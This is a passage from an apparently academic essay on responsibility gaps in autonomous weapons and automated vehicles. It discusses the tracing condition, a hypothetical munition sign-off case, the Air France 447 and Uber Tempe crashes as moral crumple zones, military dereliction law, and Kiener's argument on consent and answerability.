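Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite claims that people who depend on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the results. If that happens to commanders, they may not regard the weapon's behaviour as their own even if the law holds them strictly to account. Kraska's rule that commanders always answer for their weapons would not by itself give them a sense of ownership, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect to come from training and experience.

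They offer no data on commanders and call it "doubtful", not impossible, that commanders currently meet the tracing condition. They would welcome better training, which someone who shares Roorda's view could add to the procedure. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether existing procedures produce officers who understand these weapons, and checking that requires examining the officers.

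### Three signatures and no owner

In the example of programmers who know a machine's limits and commanders who feel responsible for it, nobody has to behave badly for a gap to appear. Programmers normally leave military decisions to commanders, and commanders normally rely on programmers for technical knowledge. The gap appears because each group relies on the other for something the other does not provide.

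This gap can remain even if everyone signs honestly. Suppose the engineer, the colonel and the lieutenant each sign for the munition, but the colonel's summary gives the error rate without mentioning the weather.

| Signer | What the signature covers | Knows that nobody tested it in dust? | Sees its behaviour as theirs to answer for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The test figures are accurate | Yes | No, because fielding it is the colonel's decision |
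| Colonel | The remaining risk is tolerable | No | Yes |
| Lieutenant | The unit will use the munition | No | Partly, but assumes that the colonel has settled whether it is safe |

All three statements are true or sincere, and the file looks complete, but nobody has "yes" in both columns. A phone call from the engineer to the colonel would fix this. A fourth signature from a legal adviser who read the same summary would not help, and it might make the others more confident.

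A single person must have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, even when the army as a whole has them, because as things stand neither the engineer nor the colonel would stop the launch. A team might cooperate well enough to prevent the accident, but it would do so by getting the warning to somebody with the authority and the will to act on it. That person would then meet the condition.

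The lieutenant's position also depends on how the choice came about. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a philosopher's example in which a captain tells a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Frances Kamm, as they report her, holds that responsibility for the threat traces to the captain, who created the choice. An army that tells a lieutenant to sign or leave the unit undefended is not threatening murder, but it too has created a choice with only bad options. An inquiry should examine who created that choice as well as what the lieutenant chose.

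### Checking the weapon, and making it possible to check

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to prevent harm, so an army has to apply it before launch, because looking for signatures after an accident is too late. The army should ask whether anyone understands the danger well enough, and feels responsible enough, to stop the attack. If no one does, the army has a reason to wait.

The airline pilot's duty to check the cockpit beforehand is an example of what van den Hoven calls "meta-task responsibility", which falls on everyone who uses such a system. Pilots can override collision avoidance, for instance when the other aircraft's pilot is plainly overriding theirs, so they should know whether the override works and when to use it. The lieutenant's equivalent duty would be to find out what conditions the munition works in, how to recognise them, and whether the unit can still stop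 a launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate Fischer and Ravizza's idea of ownership with someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and cannot blame the coin for the result. A colonel who knew about the dust and launched anyway would be in much the same position. But a colonel whose summary left out the weather thinks he is relying on a tested instrument, and it is much less clear that the same reasoning applies to him.

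Designers have the matching duty to make such checks possible. They could print the tested conditions beside the munition's error rate and have it warn the unit when visibility falls outside them. The army could also test the munition in dust. About 200 trials without an error would put the upper limit on the error rate there at about 1.8 per cent, the same as in clear weather. (With no errors in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95 per cent interval used earlier is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025.) Those trials would do more to put the colonel in a position to understand the munition than any change to the acceptance form.

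Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest a more general way to state such limits, based on the "operational design domain" that engineers define for automated cars: the roads, weather and other conditions in which the car can work. Their moral version would also cover where people ought to use the system. A hammer can serve as a weapon, for example, but that is not an acceptable use. For the munition, the technical limit might be clear weather, and the moral limit might exclude a road that farmers use, whatever the weather.

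The timing of a check also matters. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) distinguish control before a moral problem arises from control at the moment it arises. Earlier control leaves more time to think but relies on less accurate information. They recommend making moral decisions early where possible and staying able to adjust them at the last minute. The colonel can decide weeks ahead that nobody may launch in dust, but only someone on the spot can see whether there is dust tonight. Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn against giving people decisions without enough time or information, because those people then become scapegoats for faults in the design.

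### From a condition to a score

Real crashes of partly automated cars show something like the split between programmers and commanders. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), a group at Delft University of Technology that includes Santoni de Sio, examined three of them:

- In Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry's trailer that its sensors had not detected, and the driver died.
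- In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car detected a pedestrian six seconds before hitting and killing her. It determined 1.3 seconds before the collision that it needed to brake, but Uber had disabled emergency braking and the car was not designed to alert the operator, who was distracted.
- In California in 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car and its driver suffered minor injuries.

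The companies expected drivers to watch the road and intervene. Calvert and colleagues think those drivers could have understood that others might blame them, and so could have met the second part of the tracing condition. But research on monitoring shows that people who only watch a machine lose attention and react slowly, so Calvert and colleagues doubt that the drivers properly understood what the car could do or how well they themselves could take over. The designers knew the car's limits and wrote them into manuals, but they did not seem to see themselves as fair targets of blame, and many companies used disclaimers to protect themselves. On this reading nobody met both parts of the condition, even though the drivers were formally responsible.

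The study is better evidence about the drivers than about the designers, whose attitudes the Delft group inferred mostly from the companies' public disclaimers. An engineer may feel responsible for a car even if the company's lawyers deny liability. The evidence about the drivers is also limited, because the group had no information about what two of the three were doing before the crash. Still, the crashes show how a company can assign a duty that people cannot perform. Eleven Dutch driving examiners also told the group that nobody is, or feels, responsible for making sure that drivers understand the assistance functions in their cars.

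Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, had already turned the tracing condition into something evaluators can score. Their "evaluation cascade" has four steps:

1. Does somebody or something exert operational control, such as steering and braking?
2. Is a human involved?
3. Can that human understand and use the system?
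4. Can that human understand their moral responsibility for it?

Evaluators score every candidate from 0 to 5. At each step they take the highest score any candidate achieves, then carry forward the lower of that score and the previous step's result, so a low score at one step caps every later result. In their example, a car that can switch between manual and automated driving scores 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding and 2 for moral responsibility. The running results are 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score is 2. A person or system clearly has operational control of the car, but the people involved understand too little about it and about their own responsibility.

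The munition example shows a weakness in the cascade. Suppose the munition scores 5 for operational control and 4 for human involvement, and an evaluator scores the three signers as follows.

| | Engineer | Colonel | Lieutenant | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the munition | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Understands own responsibility | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Lower of the two | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Because the cascade takes the best score for each step, it combines the engineer's knowledge with the colonel's sense of responsibility and gives a final result of 4 out of 5, a good score for a situation that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count as a responsibility gap. If the evaluator instead took the lower of each person's two scores and then chose the best person, the result would be 2. The cascade can never give a lower result than this second method. Evaluators could easily fix the problem by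 requiring the same person to supply both scores.

Even after that correction, the numbers depend on the evaluators' judgement. More recent work tries to measure control directly. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a simulator, made the automation fail without warning, and linked their driving data to how they perceived the system. An army could test the colonel similarly by asking him to predict what the munition will do in simulated attacks and comparing his answers with the results.

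A score also allows for partial control, whereas the 2018 condition is either met or not. Suryana's 2026 Delft thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. That may well be right, but the colonel still has to decide whether to launch, so somebody must choose the minimum acceptable score.

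### Refusing to own the weapon

If responsibility depends on a person's attitude, people might avoid it by refusing to adopt that attitude. The philosopher Andrew Eshleman raises this problem for Fischer and Ravizza's theory of ownership, from which the tracing condition comes. He argues that a person can be responsible for an action without believing that they are. Otherwise a colonel's indifference to what he signs would protect him from blame, even though it seems to make his conduct worse.

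Fischer and Ravizza answered a similar criticism from Alfred Mele. They compare someone who does not see their own behaviour as free with a sailor whose rudder has broken through no fault of the sailor's. The sailor becomes passive about where the boat goes and lacks "self-engagement". In their view, blame is a response to conduct that has this quality. They admit that the answer is incomplete. It also does not fit the colonel well, because unlike the sailor, who can't steer, he can stop the launch whether or not he thinks of it as his decision.

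Their theory has a better answer in tracing. They say that addicts may be responsible for what the addiction makes them do if they were responsible for becoming addicted. The same could apply to a colonel who taught himself not to think about what he was signing. His indifference would result from earlier choices, and he could be to blame for those. This doesn't cover an officer whose whole training taught him that the forms were a formality. In his case, the people who trained him are more to blame.

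Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version is harder to escape because it uses the words "in a position to understand". Their condition is also a test of whether a weapon is under meaningful human control, not a theory of individual excuses. If every officer refuses to own the munition, it is not under such control and the army should not launch it. A general who knows this and orders the launch anyway can be blamed for that decision.

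### How much "in a position to understand" demands

The phrase "in a position to understand" blocks this escape, but it may also make the tracing condition too easy to meet. An army could say that it briefed the colonel for an hour, gave him the test report and obtained his signature, so he was in a position to understand everything in the report. If that is enough, a briefing and a form satisfy the condition, and the dispute with Roorda was about very little.

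The example of the programmers and commanders suggests more than this. The commanders overestimate the machine because of "insufficient training or experience", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that no one who expected to answer for the machine was in a position to appreciate its limits. They do not suppose that anyone hid those limits from the commanders, so being in a position to understand must include the competence to make sense of the information.

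According to *Truth About Tracing*, we can trace responsibility back to an earlier situation only if the person had enough control then and we could reasonably expect them to know the likely results. Drunk driving is an easy case because everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to a driver. We can't assume that a colonel knows what dust does to an image classifier. If the report gives only "400 trials, two errors, clear weather", it is debatable whether he should have worked out the danger. It would be much more reasonable to expect him to know it if the report stated that the munition may mistake trucks for armour in dust.

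Philosophers also disagree about whether a person has to be aware of doing wrong to be blameworthy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, some require actual awareness, while "capacitarians" think it is enough that the person could have been aware. The phrase "in a position to understand" puts the tracing condition on the capacitarian side. This makes sense for blame, since it would be odd to excuse an officer because he left a clear warning unread.

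Requiring only that an officer could have understood the weapon makes less sense for prevention. An officer who could have understood the danger but never read the warning will not stop the launch. He meets the condition as worded, so there is no responsibility gap, but the truck is still hit. Yet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm. Preventing harm takes someone who has actually understood the danger, but their condition as worded only ensures that there is someone to blame. An army that shares their purpose would have to check before launch that the officer who will answer for the munition knows what it does in dust, for example by asking him.

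## The case that sign-offs produce scapegoats

If nobody asks the colonel or the lieutenant what the munition does in dust, their forms do nothing to protect the truck. The forms still matter after the accident, when investigators, reporters and the driver's family want to know who was responsible. Critics think sign-offs do their damage then, by drawing blame to whoever signed, however little that person controlled. The idea owes much to the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who studied accidents involving automated machines.

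### The pilots of Air France 447

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that human operators can protect an automated system the way a car's crumple zone protects its passengers in a crash. When the system fails, the nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame, and the technology keeps its reputation. She also calls such operators "liability sponges" because they take on responsibility that nobody else has clearly accepted. This may happen by design or by accident.

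One of her main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without those readings, so the aircraft switched to a mode in which its computers no longer stopped the pilots from stalling it. One of the junior pilots wrongly pulled the nose up, but recovering from a stall requires pushing the nose down to regain speed.

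The design of the cockpit made the mistake harder to correct. One pilot pushed his control forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The wings' angle to the oncoming air reached 41 degrees, far beyond the 10 degrees at which the aircraft stalls, and the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

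The French investigators listed several causes, including poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and inadequate training, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers, and had to take over and fly by hand in an emergency.

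Elish connects this pattern to two official rules. An American regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it even though computers now do much of the flying. Regulators also treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Under a certificate approved years earlier, an autopilot that gives the pilot the specified time to take over an aircraft in trouble has worked correctly, so only the pilot can be at fault.

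Her evidence is limited to a few famous accidents that she chose, and she looked mainly at how the press covered them. She says her subject is cultural perceptions of blame, particularly in America, and not legal liability. She also accepts that the pilots had enough knowledge and time to recover when the first stall warning sounded. They made a serious mistake, but the headlines left out most of the reasons for it.

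A French court has since gone further than she did. The Standard's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* reports that in May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies, held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of 225,000 euros. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, finding that they had made mistakes but that nobody had proved those mistakes caused the crash. The presiding judge on appeal said the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Reuters' *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* adds that both companies will appeal to France's highest court, and that the head of a victims' association described the dead pilots as "rehabilitated".

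The blame eventually shifted away from the pilots, but this took two trials and a judgment of more than 400 pages, which came almost 17 years after the crash.

### The safety driver in Arizona

When Elish wrote, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Within days of the crash, the police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault and had not ruled out charges against the driver. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that Arizona prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable. According to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Uber quickly settled with the pedestrian's family, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide.

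Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The court may reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completes probation. Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road.

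The driver was herself at fault. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her lawyers said that she was looking at work messages on a company phone, and that a television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat. A driver watching the road would have had some chance to brake.

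But the NTSB's final report also describes how much of the car's safety Uber had left to her. The company had removed the second operator from its test cars. It could review recordings of its drivers, but rarely did. The car's software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and when it finally detected the emergency, it was designed to rely on the driver to take over.

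According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the driver signed a general statement that she had read, understood and would follow the rules of Uber's driver programme. Uber had no record that she had signed its ban on using handheld phones, though trainers went over the ban with her in June 2017. Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager. A safety plan would have been the natural place for a manager to accept, in writing, the risk of leaving one person alone in the car.

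Scapegoating, as defined earlier, depends on what a person knew, what they could have done, and who escaped scrutiny. Vasquez knew the rule and could have followed it, so she was not simply an innocent stand-in. The safety board also condemned Uber's "ineffective safety culture". But prosecutors never charged Uber, and they punished Vasquez for inattention that the company had made more likely and had hardly tried to detect.

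### Why people look for somebody to punish

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher offered an explanation for this pressure in a 2016 article on what he called the retribution gap. He argued that people who suffer serious harm want whoever is responsible to be punished as well as to pay compensation. As robots do more, they will cause more harm for which nobody deserves punishment, but people will still demand it.

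Compensation cannot close this gap. A government can require a manufacturer to compensate every victim without proof that it was careless, but imprisoning somebody without such proof would be unjust. Danaher listed scapegoating among the gap's dangers, because people may blame someone who does not deserve it. He also thought public trust in the law might suffer if courts punished nobody, and that opponents of retribution might use the gap to persuade others to abandon retribution.

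His argument depends on a psychological claim that the Air France case partly supports. AP's *Brazilian Grieving Father Still Seeks Justice After Airbus, Air France Guilty Verdict* reports that after the 2026 verdict, a father who had lost his son said he was unsatisfied with the conviction of the two companies because he wanted the executives of the time to go to prison. But his anger was at the people in charge, not the pilots. The retribution gap may explain why people want an individual culprit, but not why that culprit is so often the person nearest the machine.

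Organisations can influence who that person will be. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the American law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, examines why lawmakers and designers place people inside automated systems. A person may be there to correct the machine's mistakes, to slow it down or to explain its decisions to those affected. A person may also be there so that somebody is accountable. The other roles require time, information and authority, but someone who is there to absorb liability needs only to be present when the system fails. A designer who says only that there is "a human in the loop" can leave it unclear which role that human has.

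Some human approvals of attacks may be little more than a formality. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites an anonymous source's account in +972 Magazine of Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as targets for the Israeli army. The source said that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing. If that is accurate, a human authorised each of these bombings after doing almost none of the thinking that an authorisation implies.

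### How a form moves the blame

Suppose the lieutenant's acceptance form for the munition includes the sentence "I have read the operating manual, understand the munition's limitations and will use it only in suitable conditions." A careful officer might be glad to sign it. But after the munition hits the truck in dust, others can use that sentence to shift the blame onto the lieutenant in three steps.

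1. It gives the inquiry a name. Many people influenced the decision to field a munition that nobody had tested in dust, and finding out what each of them did could take months. The lieutenant's name is on the first page of the unit's file.
2. It records that the lieutenant was informed. If the lieutenant says that nobody mentioned dust, the army can point to the words "understand the munition's limitations". The manual may have been 200 pages long, or may not have mentioned dust at all.
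3. It turns the army's failure into the lieutenant's breach. Without the form, an inquiry would ask why the army fielded a munition without testing it in dust. With the form, it can ask whether the lieutenant launched in unsuitable conditions. That question has a short answer, and the answer is yes.

An accident in which operators escaped blame shows why the second step matters. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Technicians had typed commands in a sequence that triggered a software error, but the press blamed the computer and the lawsuits went to the manufacturer. Elish gives two reasons why the technicians weren't blamed. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, except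 from patients' reports of pain. The lieutenant may have been just as unaware of the danger, but the form makes it look as if the lieutenant knew.

The person who drafted the sign-off may not have intended to create a scapegoat. A legal adviser might have chosen "suitable conditions" to make lieutenants think about the weather. But the army writes the words and the lieutenant only signs them, so even a lieutenant who agrees freely has no chance to add "but nobody has told me what conditions are suitable".

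Elish gives the smaller example of Tesla, which proposed in 2015 that a driver should "sign off" on each automated lane change by operating the turn signal. This would both permit the manoeuvre and make the driver responsible for it. Records can mislead too. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, managers had directed workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that saved time and money. Two days before the accident, a test left valves closed that should have been open, and no indicator in the control room showed it. Anyone who signs for a test like that can end up answering for a shortcut that somebody else ordered.

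Newspapers blamed the Air France pilots without relying on a signed form, and Vasquez's plea concerned her conduct on the road, not the paper she had signed. These accidents show that operators attract blame, but they don't show how much a signature adds to that blame. A signature is likely to add most where somebody has to prove a charge.

### The charge that is easiest to prove

A war crime is the most serious charge for killing civilians, but it fits accidents poorly. In *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain that people could be criminally responsible if they use an autonomous weapon intending to attack protected people, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The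 war crime of indiscriminate attacks has no international definition, and failing to take precautions before an attack is not in itself an international crime.

In the munition case, everybody wanted to hit armoured vehicles. A colonel who knew that nobody had tested the munition in dust knew of a risk to civilians, but not that it would hit a truck. A colonel who failed to ask about testing knew even less. Bo notes that accidents fall outside the definitions of war crimes when the people involved lacked intent and knowledge, and that by 2025 nobody had been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

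Command responsibility has a lower standard of knowledge. As Miller explains in *Command Responsibility*, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about crimes by their forces and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report and punish them. The doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilian leadership. But armies and courts developed it for human subordinates who commit crimes. A munition cannot commit a crime, and if the lieutenant did not commit one either, the colonel has no subordinate's crime to answer for. "A Weapon is No Subordinate", a 2023 article by the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro, makes this objection.

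Miller, a US Army lawyer, thinks the doctrine can still be useful. He would define meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Commanders would have to understand a weapon's limits and explain them to their forces, restrict where and when it operates, and be able to investigate if it does something unexpected. He argues that their duties to train, investigate and correct would keep them accountable even for behaviour nobody foresaw. These duties are sensible, and a colonel who never passed on the warning about dust would have breached them. But neglecting them is not the same as being responsible for a subordinate's war crime. In the US armed forces it would look more like dereliction of duty.

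Dereliction is an offence under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. The *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which sets out how US military courts work, lists three elements that prosecutors must prove:

- The accused had certain duties.
- The accused knew, or reasonably should have known, of those duties.
- The accused was derelict in performing them, either wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency.

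Neglect here means failing to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. If the dereliction caused death or grievous bodily harm, prosecutors can prove that as a further element and seek a heavier punishment. They do not have to prove that the accused wanted to harm anyone. The *Manual* excludes ineptitude, so a recruit who tries hard but still fails the rifle test is not derelict.

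| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | The problem in the munition case | What the lieutenant's signature adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crime of attacking civilians | Intent or knowledge about the harm to civilians | Everyone meant to attack armour | Almost nothing |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish | No subordinate committed a crime | Almost nothing |
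| Dereliction of duty | A duty the accused knew or should have known, and at least neglect of it | Whether launching in dust was careless | Proof that the lieutenant knew the duty |

The signed form is convenient for prosecutors because one page may establish both what the lieutenant had to do and that the lieutenant knew it. They could often prove that knowledge from orders, manuals or training records instead, and the signature does not prove neglect.

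Involuntary manslaughter and negligent homicide, which US military law also punishes, lie between these extremes. Neither requires an intention to kill, but prosecutors must show that the accused's carelessness caused the death. This is manageable against the person who launched the munition, but much harder against a test manager who left dust out of the trials two years earlier. The prosecution of Air France and Airbus failed in 2023 because it could not prove the same kind of causal link.

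Article 92 applies equally to every rank, but junior people tend to have more specific duties, and neglect of a specific duty is easier to prove. A lieutenant who has to check visibility before launch either did so or did not. A colonel has to judge whether a risk is tolerable, and a reasonable officer might have made almost any judgement that isn't absurd. How military prosecutors and boards use this advantage has to be learned from the record of real accidents.

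A dereliction charge also changes what the case is about. The dead driver's family wants to know why the army killed him, but a court-martial for dereliction mainly decides whether an officer failed in a duty to the army. The army, which skipped the dust trials, then appears as the injured party.

Bo expects the law of war crimes to change as machines take over more of the targeting. Because people will mostly supervise, she thinks courts will pay more attention to failures to act and to risks the accused could have foreseen. That would make it easier to prosecute careless killing as such, but it could also make the operator, whose job is to supervise, the obvious defendant. Bo worries that courts will misplace responsibility on operators, and points to aviation and self-driving cars as precedents. Bo and colleagues stress that a state can also be responsible for breaches of the laws of war,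 separately from any individual. The state can't use the lieutenant's signature as a defence, though a conviction may make the public less interested in holding the state responsible.

### When a signature protects the junior

The colonel signed a form too. Suppose it reads: "Nobody has tested the munition in dust. I accept that risk and authorise launches in dust if armour threatens the ridge." The lieutenant then has a good answer to a charge of dereliction, because a reasonably prudent lieutenant may rely on a superior who knew of the danger, had the authority to accept it and put the decision in writing. Without the form, the colonel could say he had assumed the unit would wait for clear weather, and the inquiry would have to weigh the lieutenant's memory against his.

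Junior officers therefore have good reason to want paperwork, as long as it also records their seniors' decisions. Abolishing signatures would not necessarily help the victims either. Bo quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who argue that so many people can take part in a strike that "everyone involved can tell themselves they are not responsible". Targeteers rely on commanders, commanders rely on intelligence, and each can blame a civilian's death on a mistake made elsewhere. A signed record can make this harder by showing who decided what.

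Whether a senior officer's signature protects the lieutenant depends mostly on what the signed document contains. "I accept the residual risk" is nearly useless to the lieutenant, because the colonel can say he meant the 0.5 per cent error rate in clear weather. The document has to mention dust explicitly, and the person who signs it has to have the power to delay fielding the munition or order more trials. If a captain without that power accepted the risk of dust, the inquiry would have one more person to blame.

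The order of the documents also matters. If the colonel accepts the risk of dust and the lieutenant later signs a promise to launch only in suitable conditions, the army can argue that the second document replaced the first. Unless the lieutenant's form states that launches in dust were permitted, or refers to the colonel's decision, the lieutenant may lose the protection that decision gave.

The colonel may try to excuse himself by pointing to the lieutenant's form, saying that the unit had confirmed it understood the munition's limits and so he had no reason to worry. Miller's account of command responsibility helps answer this, even where the doctrine itself does not apply. Commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available, and may not rely on subordinates' assurances when they should have known those were unreliable. A colonel who had never sent the lieutenant any information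 about dust could hardly treat the lieutenant's signature as proof that the lieutenant understood it.

Finally, investigators have to see the right documents. The lieutenant's form may be in the unit's office while the colonel's is in a classified file at headquarters, unknown to the lieutenant's lawyer. Bo and colleagues think digital logs and audits could help investigators trace conduct to particular people. For the munition, a log might show which version of the test summary the colonel opened and whether it mentioned the weather. Such a log would protect the lieutenant only if investigators looked beyond the launch.

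Before anything goes wrong, an army can check whether its sign-offs would create a scapegoat. It could take one known hazard, such as dust, and look for the most senior person who explicitly accepted that risk. If the only related record is a lieutenant's promise to use the munition in suitable conditions, the forms will expose the lieutenant to blame.

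## Whether consent makes it fair to blame the signer

An army whose forms expose the lieutenant to blame can reply that the lieutenant agreed to them. Champagne and Tonkens rely on a similar reply, because the signer's consent makes blame fair in their blank check scheme. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?*, argues that consent can't make blame fair, although he thinks it can make a person responsible in a weaker sense.

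Kiener treats the blank check as a claim about a "normative power", an ability to change what people owe each other simply by communicating that one is doing so. Consent and promising are both such powers. If you tell a neighbour to take your ladder, for example, taking it is no longer theft. A general who signs a blank check would be using a similar power to make herself liable for harm that has not happened yet. Whether she has this power depends on whether she is accepting blame, punishment, a duty to explain what happened or a duty to repair the damage, because consent does not work equally well for all four.

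### Blame

Suppose the colonel knew about the dust, weighed the risk carefully and was right to launch, and the munition hit the truck anyway. Kiener counts people as at fault only if they did something harmful or wrong, or failed to do something required, without a justification or an excuse. The colonel had a justification, so blaming him would be a mistake even if he had declared that he would accept blame. If he had been careless, he would deserve blame with or without the declaration. Kiener compares such a declaration to announcing that one deserves to be hated, which gives nobody a good reason for hatred.

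He thinks this holds on each of the main theories of blame. If blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly, that judgement is false of the colonel. If blame is anger or resentment, the colonel has done nothing to resent. If blaming means changing a relationship, for example by ending a friendship, he has given nobody a reason to do so. Champagne and Tonkens could answer that societies create blame by convention. A convention can settle whom the newspapers denounce, but it can't make it true that the colonel did wrong, which is what denouncing him claims.

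The same objection applies to Taddeo and Blanchard's moral gambit. Someone who takes a permissible gamble is not at fault for losing, and someone who takes an impermissible one is at fault for gambling, whether or not they accepted the blame in advance.

Consent can still affect blame indirectly. A lieutenant who promises to check the visibility before each launch has a duty that may not have existed before, and failing to check is then a fault. Signing can itself be a fault, for instance if the lieutenant certifies having read the manual without having read it. The lieutenant deserves blame for breaking a promise or making a false statement, but not for everything the munition does.

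### Punishment

Kiener extends his argument to criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as recording what happened. The law does allow some convictions without fault, however. For an offence of strict liability, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant did the prohibited thing, but not that the defendant was to blame. Kiener gives three reasons why this is a poor model for a massacre by an autonomous weapon:

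- Strict liability offences are usually minor ones that help society to run smoothly.
- The law usually places the costs of a dangerous activity on those who gain most from it, whereas a commander uses the weapon to protect soldiers and serve the country.
- Most of these offences carry little stigma, but killing innocent people carries a great deal.

The general's agreement might make strict liability fairer, since she could have declined. Kiener replies that the general chooses only once, when she takes command, and cannot foresee the harm she will answer for. Letting her decide again during her command would be fairer to her, but then the weapon might kill somebody when nobody had accepted liability.

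That last step is the weakest part of his case. An army could forbid every launch for which nobody has accepted liability. A commander could then refuse as often as she liked without creating a responsibility gap, because the munition would stay on the ground. Champagne and Tonkens similarly conclude that nobody should deploy such robots if nobody will answer for them. But the rule would not remove the stigma of a conviction or make a blameless colonel deserve prison.

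Consent can justify removing a signer from his post more easily than it can justify blaming him. An army could appoint the colonel on the understanding that he will lose his command if his munitions kill civilians, whatever the reason. Removing him would then carry out a term he had accepted, and need not imply that he did wrong, as long as the army makes that clear publicly.

### The duty to explain

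Kiener proposes that people take on answerability rather than liability. He defines answerability as a moral obligation to explain the harm to those entitled to an explanation, which may lead to further obligations, such as apologising.

Kiener's argument starts from David Owens's account of promises. If I promise to help you move house, you gain authority over me, because you can hold me to the promise or release me from it. Kiener thinks people harmed by a machine have a similar interest. The truck driver's family want somebody to owe them an explanation, not just an official who happens to offer one, because owing it acknowledges the death as more than a misfortune or an insurance claim. It also gives the family a say in what happens next, since they can insist on the explanation or let the colonel off. The people involved in the harm have a matching interest in being able to meet this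 need. Kiener concludes that they can make themselves answerable by declaring that they are, before or after the harm.

If he is right, the colonel's superiors cannot cancel the duty by closing the file, because only the family can release him.

Only someone involved in developing or using the system can take on this duty, because the victims may see an outsider's offer as an insult or as a way of diverting attention from others. Kiener suggests considering how close the person was to the harm and how important their contribution was. The lieutenant was closest to the truck, but the colonel's decision and the engineer's silence probably mattered more, so an explanation from the lieutenant alone would leave out most of what the family wants to know.

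Kiener would also allow an army to make answerability a condition of holding certain posts. He calls this strict answerability, because the holder owes an explanation even without being at fault. Having to explain is a much lighter burden than being punished, so his objections to strict liability don't apply. The army could then require a general to account for everything the munition does, but nobody could blame her unless she had done something wrong.

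One objection is that signing adds nothing, because the family's need for an explanation already creates the duty. Kiener replies that wanting to be owed something doesn't make anybody owe it. He has no duty to paint his neighbour's house, however strongly the neighbour wishes he had one. This answers the objection as stated, but on Himmelreich's account the colonel is already answerable because he gave the order. Signing therefore matters most for people whose involvement would not by itself make them answerable, such as a designer or a staff officer. For the colonel, a signature can at least make the duty more specific, for example by committing him to meet the family within a month and bring the test records.

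### The duty to repair

A guarantor's signature shows that consent can create a duty to pay. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that people who build and use autonomous systems often have duties to make amends without having agreed to anything.

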